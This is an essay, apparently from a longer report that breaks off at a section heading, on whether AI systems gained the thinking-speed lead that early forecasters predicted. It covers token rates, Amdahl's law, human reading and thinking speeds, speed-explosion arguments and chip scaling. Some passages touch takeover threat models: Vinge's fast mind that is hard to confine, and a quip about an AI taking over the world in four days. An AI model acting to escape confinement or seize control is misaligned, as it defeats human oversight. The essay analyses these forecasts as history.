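# Did AI Get Its Expected Speed Advantage? Early Forecasts of Fast Machine Thought and the Systems That Emerged

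## What does it mean to say that a machine thinks faster than a person?

From the 1960s to the 2010s, many writers on advanced artificial intelligence expected that a machine able to think like a person would do so far faster, perhaps millions of times faster, because electronic switches work much faster than nerve cells. This expectation supported forecasts that AI would go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within months or less (a fast "takeoff"), and the worry that people would have no time to react. The AI systems that spread in the 2020s are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer by writing text. They run on the kind of fast electronics the forecasters had in mind. It is harder to say whether they have the expected speed advantage, because "faster" has several meanings here, and a machine can be far ahead in one sense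 and behind in another.

The clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and usually much less often. The chip's clock is millions of times faster, yet a chatbot's text can appear on screen at roughly the speed a person reads.

Most of the shortfall in speed arises between the chip's clock cycle and the finished word. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, the model runs a calculation once through all the layers of its network, which is called a forward pass. An ordinary model can't start on the next token until it has the current one, because each token depends on everything before it.

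The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives rough timings for these steps on Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. A neural network's basic operation is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Even the smallest such multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, because fetching data and setting up the operation both take time. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must be done one after the other. A forward pass therefore takes about 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens a second and about 28 million ticks per token.

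The essay describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed. That is a little generous to the human: at three quarters of a word per token it comes to 2,250 words a minute, at least seven times what most people manage. The machine keeps a lead, then, but a single-digit one where the clock comparison promised millions. (The 50 is an estimate for chips that their owners run efficiently. It isn't a limit set by physics.)

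### Four things that "speed" can mean

Clock rates and firing rates are speeds of components. They affect the speed of the whole system only through many intermediate steps, and the number of steps differs between a chip and a brain.

The speed of text is the number of words or tokens that appear each second in a single answer. It is closer to what people mean by fast thinking, and it is a kind of serial speed, which is how quickly one mind or program completes steps that must follow one another. Latency is the time a step takes from start to result, so a latency of 20 milliseconds per token means a serial speed of 50 tokens a second.

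For most purposes, the time a machine takes to finish a task to a given standard is a more useful measure than how fast it produces text, because fast text can still be bad. A model with fewer layers writes faster and, other things equal, worse, which is one reason why OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced each token sooner than its stronger successor, GPT-4. In chess, the computer Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it needed supercomputer hardware to do so. Chess programs on consumer hardware had very fast processors too, but according to a comment beneath *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, they could play at the level of top humans that year only with orders of magnitude more time than the humans had.

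The gap also depends on the task. According to another comment in the same discussion, computers are at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people at multiplying 32-bit integers, but only about 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 20) faster at writing text. Any claim that a machine is so many times faster therefore needs a stated measure. The speed-up factor is a system's serial speed divided by a person's on the same measure, whether that is words, tokens or finished tasks.

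Throughput is the total work done per second across everything running at once. One chip can serve many users in the same forward pass, and a company can run many thousands of chips, but neither makes a single answer arrive sooner. The essay favors comparing humans and machines on throughput rather than serial speed. It takes a common estimate of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second for one brain, multiplies by eight billion people, and suggests that if all the world's AI systems together did orders of magnitude more than that, there would be a good case for calling AI cognition faster in an important sense. Throughput seems a fair measure of how much thinking goes on, but it is a poor guide to how soon a particular piece of thinking will be done.

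### One fast worker or a hundred ordinary ones

Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours. A single worker who thinks and acts at 100 times human speed finishes it in one hour. A team of 100 workers at ordinary human speed has the same throughput, 100 hours of human work every hour. But if half of the job must be done in sequence, with each step waiting on the one before, that half takes 50 hours regardless of the team's size. The other half, divided perfectly among the 100 workers, takes half an hour. The total is 50.5 hours, so the team finishes the job slightly less than twice as fast as one person.

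Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can be shared among *n* workers, and the rest can't be shared at all, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *n*)

With *f* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.98. As *n* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *f*), which is 2 in this case. Even a small sequential part eventually limits the speed-up. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, calculate this for a program that is 99 per cent shareable. It runs 14 times faster on 16 processors, 72 times faster on 256, and only 91 times faster on 1,024, against a ceiling of 100.

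Gene Amdahl, for whom the law is named, was at IBM when he made the argument in a short paper without equations. Amdahl (1967) was defending the single fast processor against people who held that real progress would now come only from linking many computers. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in working programs managed data, and that this housekeeping appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third. From this alone he concluded that parallel machines could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate.

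The formula overstates the benefit of large teams because it assumes that the shareable work divides perfectly and that coordination adds nothing to it. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. Because of such losses, and because some work must be done in sequence, doubling the number of workers less than doubles progress. This shortfall can be called the parallel penalty.

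In another respect, the formula understates what large teams can do, because it assumes a job of fixed size. In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential part can become negligible when the problem grows with the machine. If a job has the same 50 sequential hours but 5,000 shareable ones, one person needs 5,050 hours and a hundred ordinary workers need 100, so the team is about 50 times faster. A single worker at 100 times human speed needs 50.5 hours, which is only about twice as fast as the team. The value of serial speed thus depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence, and for most interesting work, such as scientific research, nobody knows *f* with any precision.

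Amdahl's law applies to any improvement that speeds up only part of a job, including faster thinking. If a person spends 10 hours of a 100-hour job waiting for a chemical reaction or a delivery and the rest thinking, a worker who thinks 100 times faster needs 10.9 hours instead of one, and so finishes the job about 9 times faster.

### How fast does a person think?

A speed-up factor also needs a human number to divide by, and the human numbers are shakier than one might hope.

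*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a recommended rate of 160 words a minute for narrating instructional material in English, and audiobooks run at 140 to 180. These rates are meant for comfortable listening, so they are weak evidence of how fast a person can speak. Typing is slower than speech. The paper assumes 120 words a minute for an advanced typist, while The New York Times (2024) reported an average of 51 among 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study.

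The usual figure for silent reading speed, 300 words a minute, is probably too high. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, traces it to a 1901 experiment in which 20 university students read pages of an interesting novel at 321 to 355 words a minute. Later researchers often tested students on short, easy paragraphs and got similar results. Brysbaert's own analysis of 190 studies, with 18,573 participants, gives an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. By that estimate, the usual figure overstates the average reading speed for non-fiction by about a quarter.

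Thinking speed matters most and is the worst measured. AI forecasters have used a rate of 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens a minute (8.3 a second). The figure comes from Korba's research on what people say to themselves while silently solving verbal problems. *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*, a post by Curionic, reproduces an abstract that describes the method. Subjects first reported the clipped words that had gone through their minds, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The rate is 380 words a minute when counting the clipped words and about 4,200 when counting the expanded statements.

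The choice between the two estimates of human thinking speed changes every comparison with machines by a factor of eleven. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is six times as fast as a person who thinks at 380 words a minute, but about half as fast as one who thinks at 4,200.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor of a model at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
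| Typing, average | 51 | 1.1 | 44 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 2.7 | 19 |
| Speech | 160 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Reading, average for non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 9 |
| Reading, customary figure | 300 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Thought, clipped words | 380 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Thought, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 0.5 |

The figure of 4,200 is almost certainly wrong if taken literally as the speed of a silent voice speaking in sentences. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults time themselves producing sentences silently and aloud, and the silent sentences were only slightly faster. In an earlier thesis, *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Brock (2008) found no significant difference between the two. When they spelled out their reasoning afterwards, Korba's subjects may also have added steps they had never gone through.

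Still, the larger number can't simply be thrown out. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, a review of the field, distinguish expanded inner speech, which resembles talking, from condensed inner speech, in which a word or two stands for a whole thought. On Fernyhough's account the condensed form is the default. Language models mostly reason in something like full sentences. If a person's clipped phrase does the work of a model's paragraph, the fair comparison is with the expanded count, and much of the machine's apparent lead in words is just wordiness. If the paragraph contains real steps that the person skipped, the lower figure is nearer the mark. No experiment has settled this, and the underlying data are weak in any case: inner speech can't be observed directly, it varies a great deal between people, and the two Korba rates both rest on self-report. The best argument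 for 380 may be that it lies in the same general range as reading and fast listening. (Even there it is on the high side, since studies that Brysbaert reviews found that comprehension of speeded-up speech drops more steeply beyond about 275 words a minute.)

Zheng and Meister measure human behaviour in bits rather than words, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. Other skills give similar results. A champion at solving the Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, and the cube has about 2^65 arrangements, which gives 11.8 bits a second. The rate is about 5 for memorising binary digits and about 18 for memorising a pack of cards. Speech (39) and reading (28 to 45)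 are higher, though they think the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. They consider many of their estimates accurate to within a factor of two.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of ten bits a second measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second, so it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument close to airtight. The measure is useful for comparing tasks that involve no words. It adds little for text, since a model that writes 50 tokens a second exceeds ten bits a second by a factor of 19, the same factor by which it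 outpaces the typist.

Zheng and Meister also report that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits a second, as much as the whole person does, and that the senses take in about a billion bits a second. Yet conscious thought appears strictly serial. People follow one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. A person's serial speed and throughput in deliberate thinking are therefore nearly equal, whereas a chip that answers many users at once has a throughput many times its serial speed.

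## What did early forecasters expect from machine speed?

Early forecasters had no thinking machine to time, so they relied on two arguments about how fast one would be. In the first, usually called the speed explosion, they noted that computers had long been getting faster and reasoned that once computers did the work of designing computers, speed would grow faster and faster, in principle without limit. In the second, they compared the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain and concluded that machines would have a large but fixed advantage, usually a factor of a million or more. The two arguments often appeared together, but either can be wrong even if the other is right.

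The most famous forecast of runaway progress was based on machines designing better machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, "however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

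I. J. Good's argument does not depend on how fast the machine thinks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated it as numbered premises and separated speed from intelligence. He did not count a mind as more intelligent if it ran faster with no other relevant change. On Chalmers's reading, the crucial assumption is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to 5 per cent in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent.

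Good's argument also gives no timescale. It yields a series of better and better machines, but the series might take a month or a century. To conclude that it would happen "soon", a loose standard that may mean decades, Chalmers brings speed back into the argument. He adds the premise that smarter-than-human systems would run on hardware much faster than brains, so the later steps would go much faster than the first.

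### Four years to infinity

The argument for a speed explosion implies a timetable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, laid it out in four lines on a mailing list when he was seventeen (*Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky, 1996). He argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. He concluded that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

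The arithmetic is short. Suppose machine researchers start out thinking at human speed and need two years to double the speed of computers. They then move onto the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the intervals add up to a finite sum:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

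After *n* doublings, the researchers run 2^*n* times as fast as a person, and 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed. They run about a thousand times as fast after ten doublings, with a day and a half of the four years left, and a million times as fast after twenty, with two minutes left.

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they would work well together. If each generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers doesn't take the infinity literally, because the laws of physics limit both. But human brains are unlikely to be near those limits, so machines might still far surpass people.

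The series sums to four years only if speed keeps doubling for a fixed amount of design work, faster chips make designers faster, and no other part of the cycle is slow. Readers of the mailing list immediately challenged the assumption of continued doubling.

Yudkowsky had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that smarter beings would keep producing still smarter ones at an increasing rate. Hanson's concern was that the task might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky argued that a speed explosion avoided this problem because it required only "recursive Moore's Law", not extra smartness. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though forecasters often used the name loosely for any steady growth in computing. Another participant (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest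 V1 #110*, agreed that gains in speed alone would be enough once machines had reached human equivalence. Hanson (1996), in a reply under the same heading, answered that computer power isn't smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

The request for an argument was the more damaging reply, as a small change to the sum shows. If each doubling requires *r* times as much thinking as the one before, each calendar interval is *r*/2 times as long as the last. With *r* = 1 the total is Yudkowsky's four years, and with *r* = 1.5 it is eight. With *r* = 2 every doubling takes two calendar years, as it did when people did the research, and there is no explosion. Above 2, progress slows down. Speed therefore doesn't remove Hanson's worry about difficulty, because the outcome still depends on how many subjective years each doubling needs.

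In his long 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson opened with the example of companies whose tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a closed loop. He thought such loops contributed to ordinary growth and occasionally had conditions especially favourable to mutual improvement.

Leitl (1996), also writing under *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, said the doubling had already stopped. Leitl argued that computing was in a "saturation zone", that memory bandwidth (the bytes per second a chip can read from its memory) was hardly rising, and that the next jump would come from massively parallel machines. The forecast was early, since clock speeds kept climbing until about 2004, but it was right about the direction.

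In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) says a speed explosion depends on whether the minds producing faster hardware can take advantage of it. Sotala also notes that recent gains in computing power had been increasingly parallel. By Amdahl's law, several orders of magnitude more computing power might then bring only a modest gain in speed. A mind might still use the extra power to pursue more trains of thought at once or weigh more considerations in a decision, which Sotala compares to having a larger working memory. In the terms used here, the hardware would raise the mind's throughput and perhaps its quality, but leave its serial speed about the same.

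Sotala names the time needed to physically build computers as a possible bottleneck. The effect of such a delay is easy to underestimate. Suppose that of the original two years, eighteen months go on thinking and six on building a factory and making the chips, and that faster thinking shortens only the eighteen months. The intervals become 2 years, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, and they never fall below six months. Ten doublings now take eight years instead of four, and twenty take thirteen. The infinity is gone, and what remains is steady exponential growth with a doubling time of six months. (That would still be extraordinary. A fixed delay removes the explosion in the mathematical sense and leaves a very fast industry.)

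### Solomonoff's version, in which nobody thinks faster

Chalmers and Sotala both trace the speed explosion to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, an essay by Ray Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning. The essay mentions fast machines in passing, but it derives runaway growth from equations that contain only the price of computing and the number of scientists.

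Solomonoff reasoned that computing was halving in cost every four years through the efforts of a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, "the halving time itself will halve", from four years to two. More machines would then cost less, which would allow still more of them. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on machines. Then

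d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

The first equation says that the community grows with the money spent and with what the money buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. *A* is about 0.173 a year, the value at which a community of constant size 1 doubles *x* every four years. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A* (*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

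Because growth rises with the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. At *R* = 1, one year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, and the community becomes infinite in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.5.

Solomonoff estimated that the hardware to match one brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost 100 billion. Forty more years of halving would bring that down to 100 million dollars. From then on, spending ten million dollars a year would take his equations to infinity in 11 years. He noted that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down. He also noted that the fall in prices had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale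 integrated circuits, and he called belief in those not yet discovered "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely, and compared it to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power and computers in a single year.

In this model, *c* measures throughput, so the equations would be the same if each artificial scientist thought at exactly human speed. They do require that twice as many scientists make progress twice as fast, with no loss from working in parallel. Most experience of large projects contradicts this, but in an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff argued that machines would exceed the requirement. Two human scientists communicate through speech, a very narrow channel, whereas all parts of a large machine could have rapid access to each other in full detail. A machine with *n* times the capacity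 might therefore be much more than *n* times as productive. Solomonoff also regarded large parallel computers as "most certainly the least expensive way" to match the brain's capacity, because the serial machines of 1985 seemed to fall short of it.

The phrase "computer power" in Yudkowsky's 1996 message is ambiguous. If it means the speed of a single chain of steps, the designers get faster. It could also mean the amount of computing that a fixed amount of money buys. In that case the number of designers grows, and the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … applies only under Solomonoff's assumption about teamwork.

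### Neurons, switches and the factor of a million

John von Neumann, a designer of early computers, had already compared neurons with artificial switches in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Neurons are slow, small and very numerous, while artificial switches are fast but far fewer in any one machine. Von Neumann expected an efficient brain to handle many things at once and an efficient computer to take them more nearly one at a time. He used the difference in speed to explain this difference in organisation, not to forecast fast artificial minds.

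In the 1980s, researchers in connectionism, the study of networks of simple neuron-like units from which today's neural networks descend, turned the same comparison into a rule. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard published this "hundred-step rule" in 1982, and *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) explains the reasoning. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each basic operation, so the brain can't be using more than about a hundred steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general.

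Under the rule, the brain can do hard things quickly only by doing a great many things at once. The number of neurons, about 10^11, then becomes a constraint too. Feldman and colleagues point out that a visual system can't reserve a separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. With more than a million cells, that would take about 10^12 units, more than the brain contains.

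In *The Architecture of Mind*, David Rumelhart wrote that neurons operate on a scale of milliseconds and computer components on a scale of nanoseconds, a difference of a factor of a million. He inferred that minds and conventional computers probably use fundamentally different kinds of algorithms, because slow but plentiful parts suit different methods than fast ones do. Feldman and colleagues also described electronic switches as "a million times faster" than neurons, but they thought size and connections were a much more serious problem for artificial systems than speed. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while components on conventional chips rarely connected to as many as six. The connectionists therefore saw the speed difference mainly as a reason to study parallel computing.

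Writers on the future of AI drew a bolder conclusion from the same numbers. They argued that if slow neurons had forced evolution to use parallel methods, a mind made of fast parts would not be limited to them. It could run the brain's methods far faster, or use methods that require too many sequential steps for any brain to finish in a useful time.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the online text of a 1993 essay, the science fiction writer and mathematician expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge reasoned that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, that people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and that machines would run such trials much faster again. To illustrate how hard a fast mind would be to confine, Vinge imagined one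 that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. But Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight.

A contributor to a later online exchange, excerpted in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, objected that speed did not obviously drive progress. The contributor argued that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the "cycle speed" of the brains responsible.

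In the 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky used the component comparison to argue that the laws of physics permit a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in just over half a minute. Yudkowsky did not say when one might exist or claim that the first capable AI would be that fast.

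In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed speed among the advantages a machine might have. They cited the hundred-step rule as a reason to think that long sequential processes might do some mental work better than brains can. But they said their argument did not assume that faster computers would mean faster "thought". Better algorithms, easy copying and more hardware could support the argument without that assumption.

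Sotala considered small speedups rather than the popular figure of a million. A mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each one of ours. A mind only 10 per cent faster would gain more than a month each year, enough to outcompete an equally skilled and equipped rival. The example deserves more attention because it shows that serial speed can matter at factors far below a million.

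The best-known comparison of neuron and processor speeds is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compared a neuron's peak rate of about 200 firings a second with a processor clock of about two billion ticks a second, a ratio of ten million. The book also made "speed superintelligence" a separate category, defined as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, without mentioning speed.

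Turning that ratio into a speed-up factor for a mind requires knowing how many machine steps replace one step of the brain. The mind would run ten million times as fast as a human's if one machine step were enough, but only at human speed if it took ten million. Nobody in 2014 could know this number for an AI that uses its own methods, and most of the texts above don't try to estimate it.

### What a long chain of steps might be worth

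In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest argument for valuing serial speed. He treats time as an economic resource and defines it as the ability of events to happen one after another. People had to discover electricity before they could invent the transistor. The main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is a chain of such discoveries, which a larger eleventh-century population could not have made all at once.

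Computers hold enormous amounts of time in this sense. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A single processor of 2013 got through about 10^14 successive operations in a day. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second manages fewer than ten million. (One operation on a processor is a very simple event, as Yudkowsky admits, and so is the firing of a neuron.)

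Yudkowsky also argues in the same work that extra time is more useful than extra people. Intel's research budget was about 17 per cent of sales, so it might have been able to double its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, but it had not done so. Yudkowsky inferred that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. He also wrote that scientific progress seemed no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he acknowledged that this was an impression and not a measurement.

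Another piece of evidence is the 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team." More than fifty thousand people took part, with about five thousand voting on a typical move and young chess stars coordinating them. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. A single brain had beaten thousands of people who could share their thoughts only through speech and votes. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which weakens the example a good deal.

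Yudkowsky later abandoned the 1996 argument for a speed explosion. Yudkowsky's personal website had already declared everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and in 2013 Yudkowsky gave three reasons for dropping the argument. Better algorithms would probably contribute more than better chips. An AI looking for quick gains would spread onto existing computers rather than wait for slow and expensive factories to produce a new generation. Even Intel's new factories had not raised serial speeds very much since 2004. Yudkowsky therefore no longer thought it probable that gains in hardware speed would be "a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion".

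After this change, Yudkowsky still expected "incredibly fast thinking" to appear sooner or later, because processors already performed successive steps much faster than brains. He thought a first AI would probably waste much of that speed through clumsy design, and that better algorithms could recover it, perhaps gradually and perhaps in one large jump. He found it "hard to guess" at what stage of an AI's growth this would happen. Unlike the 1996 claim, this one doesn't depend on chips getting any faster.

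Yudkowsky describes a widespread speculation that strong AIs would think very fast because computers are very fast. He also considers the objection that fast thought may be of little use to a mind that has to observe and act through slow instruments. In high-energy physics and astronomy, researchers already schedule every minute on the apparatus, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, where progress depends on thinking rather than equipment. To judge where most research falls between the two, Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories shut down overnight so that researchers can sleep. He argues that they would not leave their equipment idle if it were the limit, so human thinking must be the limit in most fields.

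The test shows where the limit lies at human speed. It is weaker evidence about a mind a thousand times faster, which would soon use up whatever slack the equipment has. Yudkowsky accepts that such a mind might spend much of its subjective time waiting, though the wait could still look short from outside. In a footnote he calls implausibly anthropomorphic, he jokes about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains of having waited twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-made proteins to arrive. These figures imply a speed-up of about 1.8 million times.

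### Speed at a price

Claims about speed are easiest to interpret when the machine is a copy of a brain. A whole brain emulation (also called an upload) would reproduce a particular brain in software, closely enough to behave the same way. Because it would go through the same steps as the original, running it twice as fast would halve the time for every piece of thinking, with no need to estimate how machine steps compare with brain steps. The computing would still have to be paid for.

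Hanson built an economic analysis on that cost. The 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats computers that run emulations as a substitute for skilled workers. Yudkowsky summarises the result as a world economy that doubles within months, although no mind in the model is smarter than an existing human. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), emulations or their employers buy speed. Over a wide range, an emulation that runs ten times as fast costs about ten times as much per hour. The typical emulation runs about a thousand times as fast as a person. Some could run a million times as fast, but that is too expensive for most work. An emulation's speed therefore depends on prices, and the same hardware can run one fast mind or many slow ones.

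In 1993, Vinge thought human-level AI was unlikely until hardware matched the brain, though he noted the "far-fetched possibility" of achieving it on weaker machines by giving up speed.

Forecasters could not reliably predict how fast a mind would run on a given computer, because estimates of the computing power needed to match human speed varied so widely. For emulations, Sotala reports a range of 10^18 to 10^25 arithmetic operations a second, from work by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought a million dollars would buy that much computing power sometime between 2019 and 2044. For an AI built on other principles, the estimates Sotala collects go down to 10^11, which is lower than the highest emulation estimate by a factor of 10^14. On a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, a mind that needs 10^11 to match human speed might run ten million times faster than a person, if its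 work could be done in sequence that quickly, while one that needs 10^25 would run ten million times slower.

Some people expected the first AIs to be slow. The forum post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* concluded that the first human-level AIs were "not likely to be fast thinkers". It cited one of the world's largest computers, which needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. At that rate, an AI would think 2,400 times more slowly than a person. Yudkowsky had heard a similar objection from friends, who said the first advanced AI might already use a large share of the world's computers and still be slow, so that nobody could speed it up without waiting for better chips. He couldn't rule this out, but suspected that such a wasteful system would have the most to gain from better algorithms, so it might not stay slow.

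### Who claimed what

In the table below, speedups of a million times or more refer to components, to what is physically possible, or to emulations. Only one forecast predicted an explosion of speed tied to the first human-level systems and gave dates for it, and its author later withdrew the reasoning behind it.

| Source | Claim | Speed-up factor | What the claim concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | Fast artificial parts favour serial machines, slow neurons favour parallel brains | None for minds | Components and how to organise them |
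| Good, 1965 | A machine "could design even better machines" | None | Machines far beyond human level |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | "the halving time itself will halve" | None for a single mind; 100-fold growth of the scientific community | A large population of human-level systems |
| Feldman and colleagues, 1987 | Electronic switches are "a million times faster" | 1,000,000 | Components only |
| Vinge, 1993 | Further progress "on a still-shorter time scale" | None forecast; 1,000,000 in a thought experiment | Greater-than-human intelligence |
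| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computer power "goes to infinity" in four years | Unlimited | The first human-level systems |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Physics permits a brain that computes far faster than ours | 1,000,000 | Physical possibility |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Faster designers and "an ever-faster design cycle" | Up to the limits of physics | Analysis of a conditional argument |
| Sotala, 2012 | A digital mind "could run on a faster timescale than we do" | 1.1 and 2, as illustrations | Emulations and other digital minds |
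| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Faster computers need not mean faster thought | None assumed | Human-level AI and beyond |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | "incredibly fast thinking is likely to arrive at some point" | None stated | AI at an unspecified stage of growth |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" | 10,000,000 for components | Physical possibility, with emulations as the main example |
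| Hanson, 2016 | Emulations run at whatever speed is worth its cost | About 1,000 for a typical emulation | Brain emulations |
| *The first AI probably won't be very smart* | The first AIs are "not likely to be fast thinkers" | 1/2,400 | The first human-level systems |

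## Why did computers become parallel instead of faster?

The 1996 timetable, in which computer power goes to infinity within four years, extrapolated a real trend. From the mid-1980s until the end of 2004, manufacturers made processors faster mainly by raising the clock rate, so old programs ran faster on new computers without being changed. They could do this because of a property of transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up most of a chip's circuitry.

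Robert Dennard of IBM and five colleagues described that property in 1974, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the reasoning. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next, and lower its operating voltage by the same factor. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of each switch depends on the capacitance of the wiring (how much charge it holds per volt) and on the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by κ because the wires are shorter, and the squared voltage falls by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, or about 2.7. The heat from each square millimetre is a product of four quantities:

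power density = transistors per mm² × capacitance × clock rate × voltage²

Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips shrank the transistors' dimensions and voltage by a factor of κ. Transistor density then changed by a factor of κ², capacitance per transistor by 1/κ, clock frequency by κ and the square of the voltage by 1/κ². Power per unit area is proportional to the product of these four quantities, so it stayed the same. With κ at about 1.4, a new chip could have twice the transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast without running any hotter per square millimetre.

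In practice, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density kept climbing even after voltages began to fall, so part of the increase in speed came from using more power and producing more heat. Still, for 30 years designers could count on better technology to rescue their projects, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues wrote in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*.

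### The voltage stops falling

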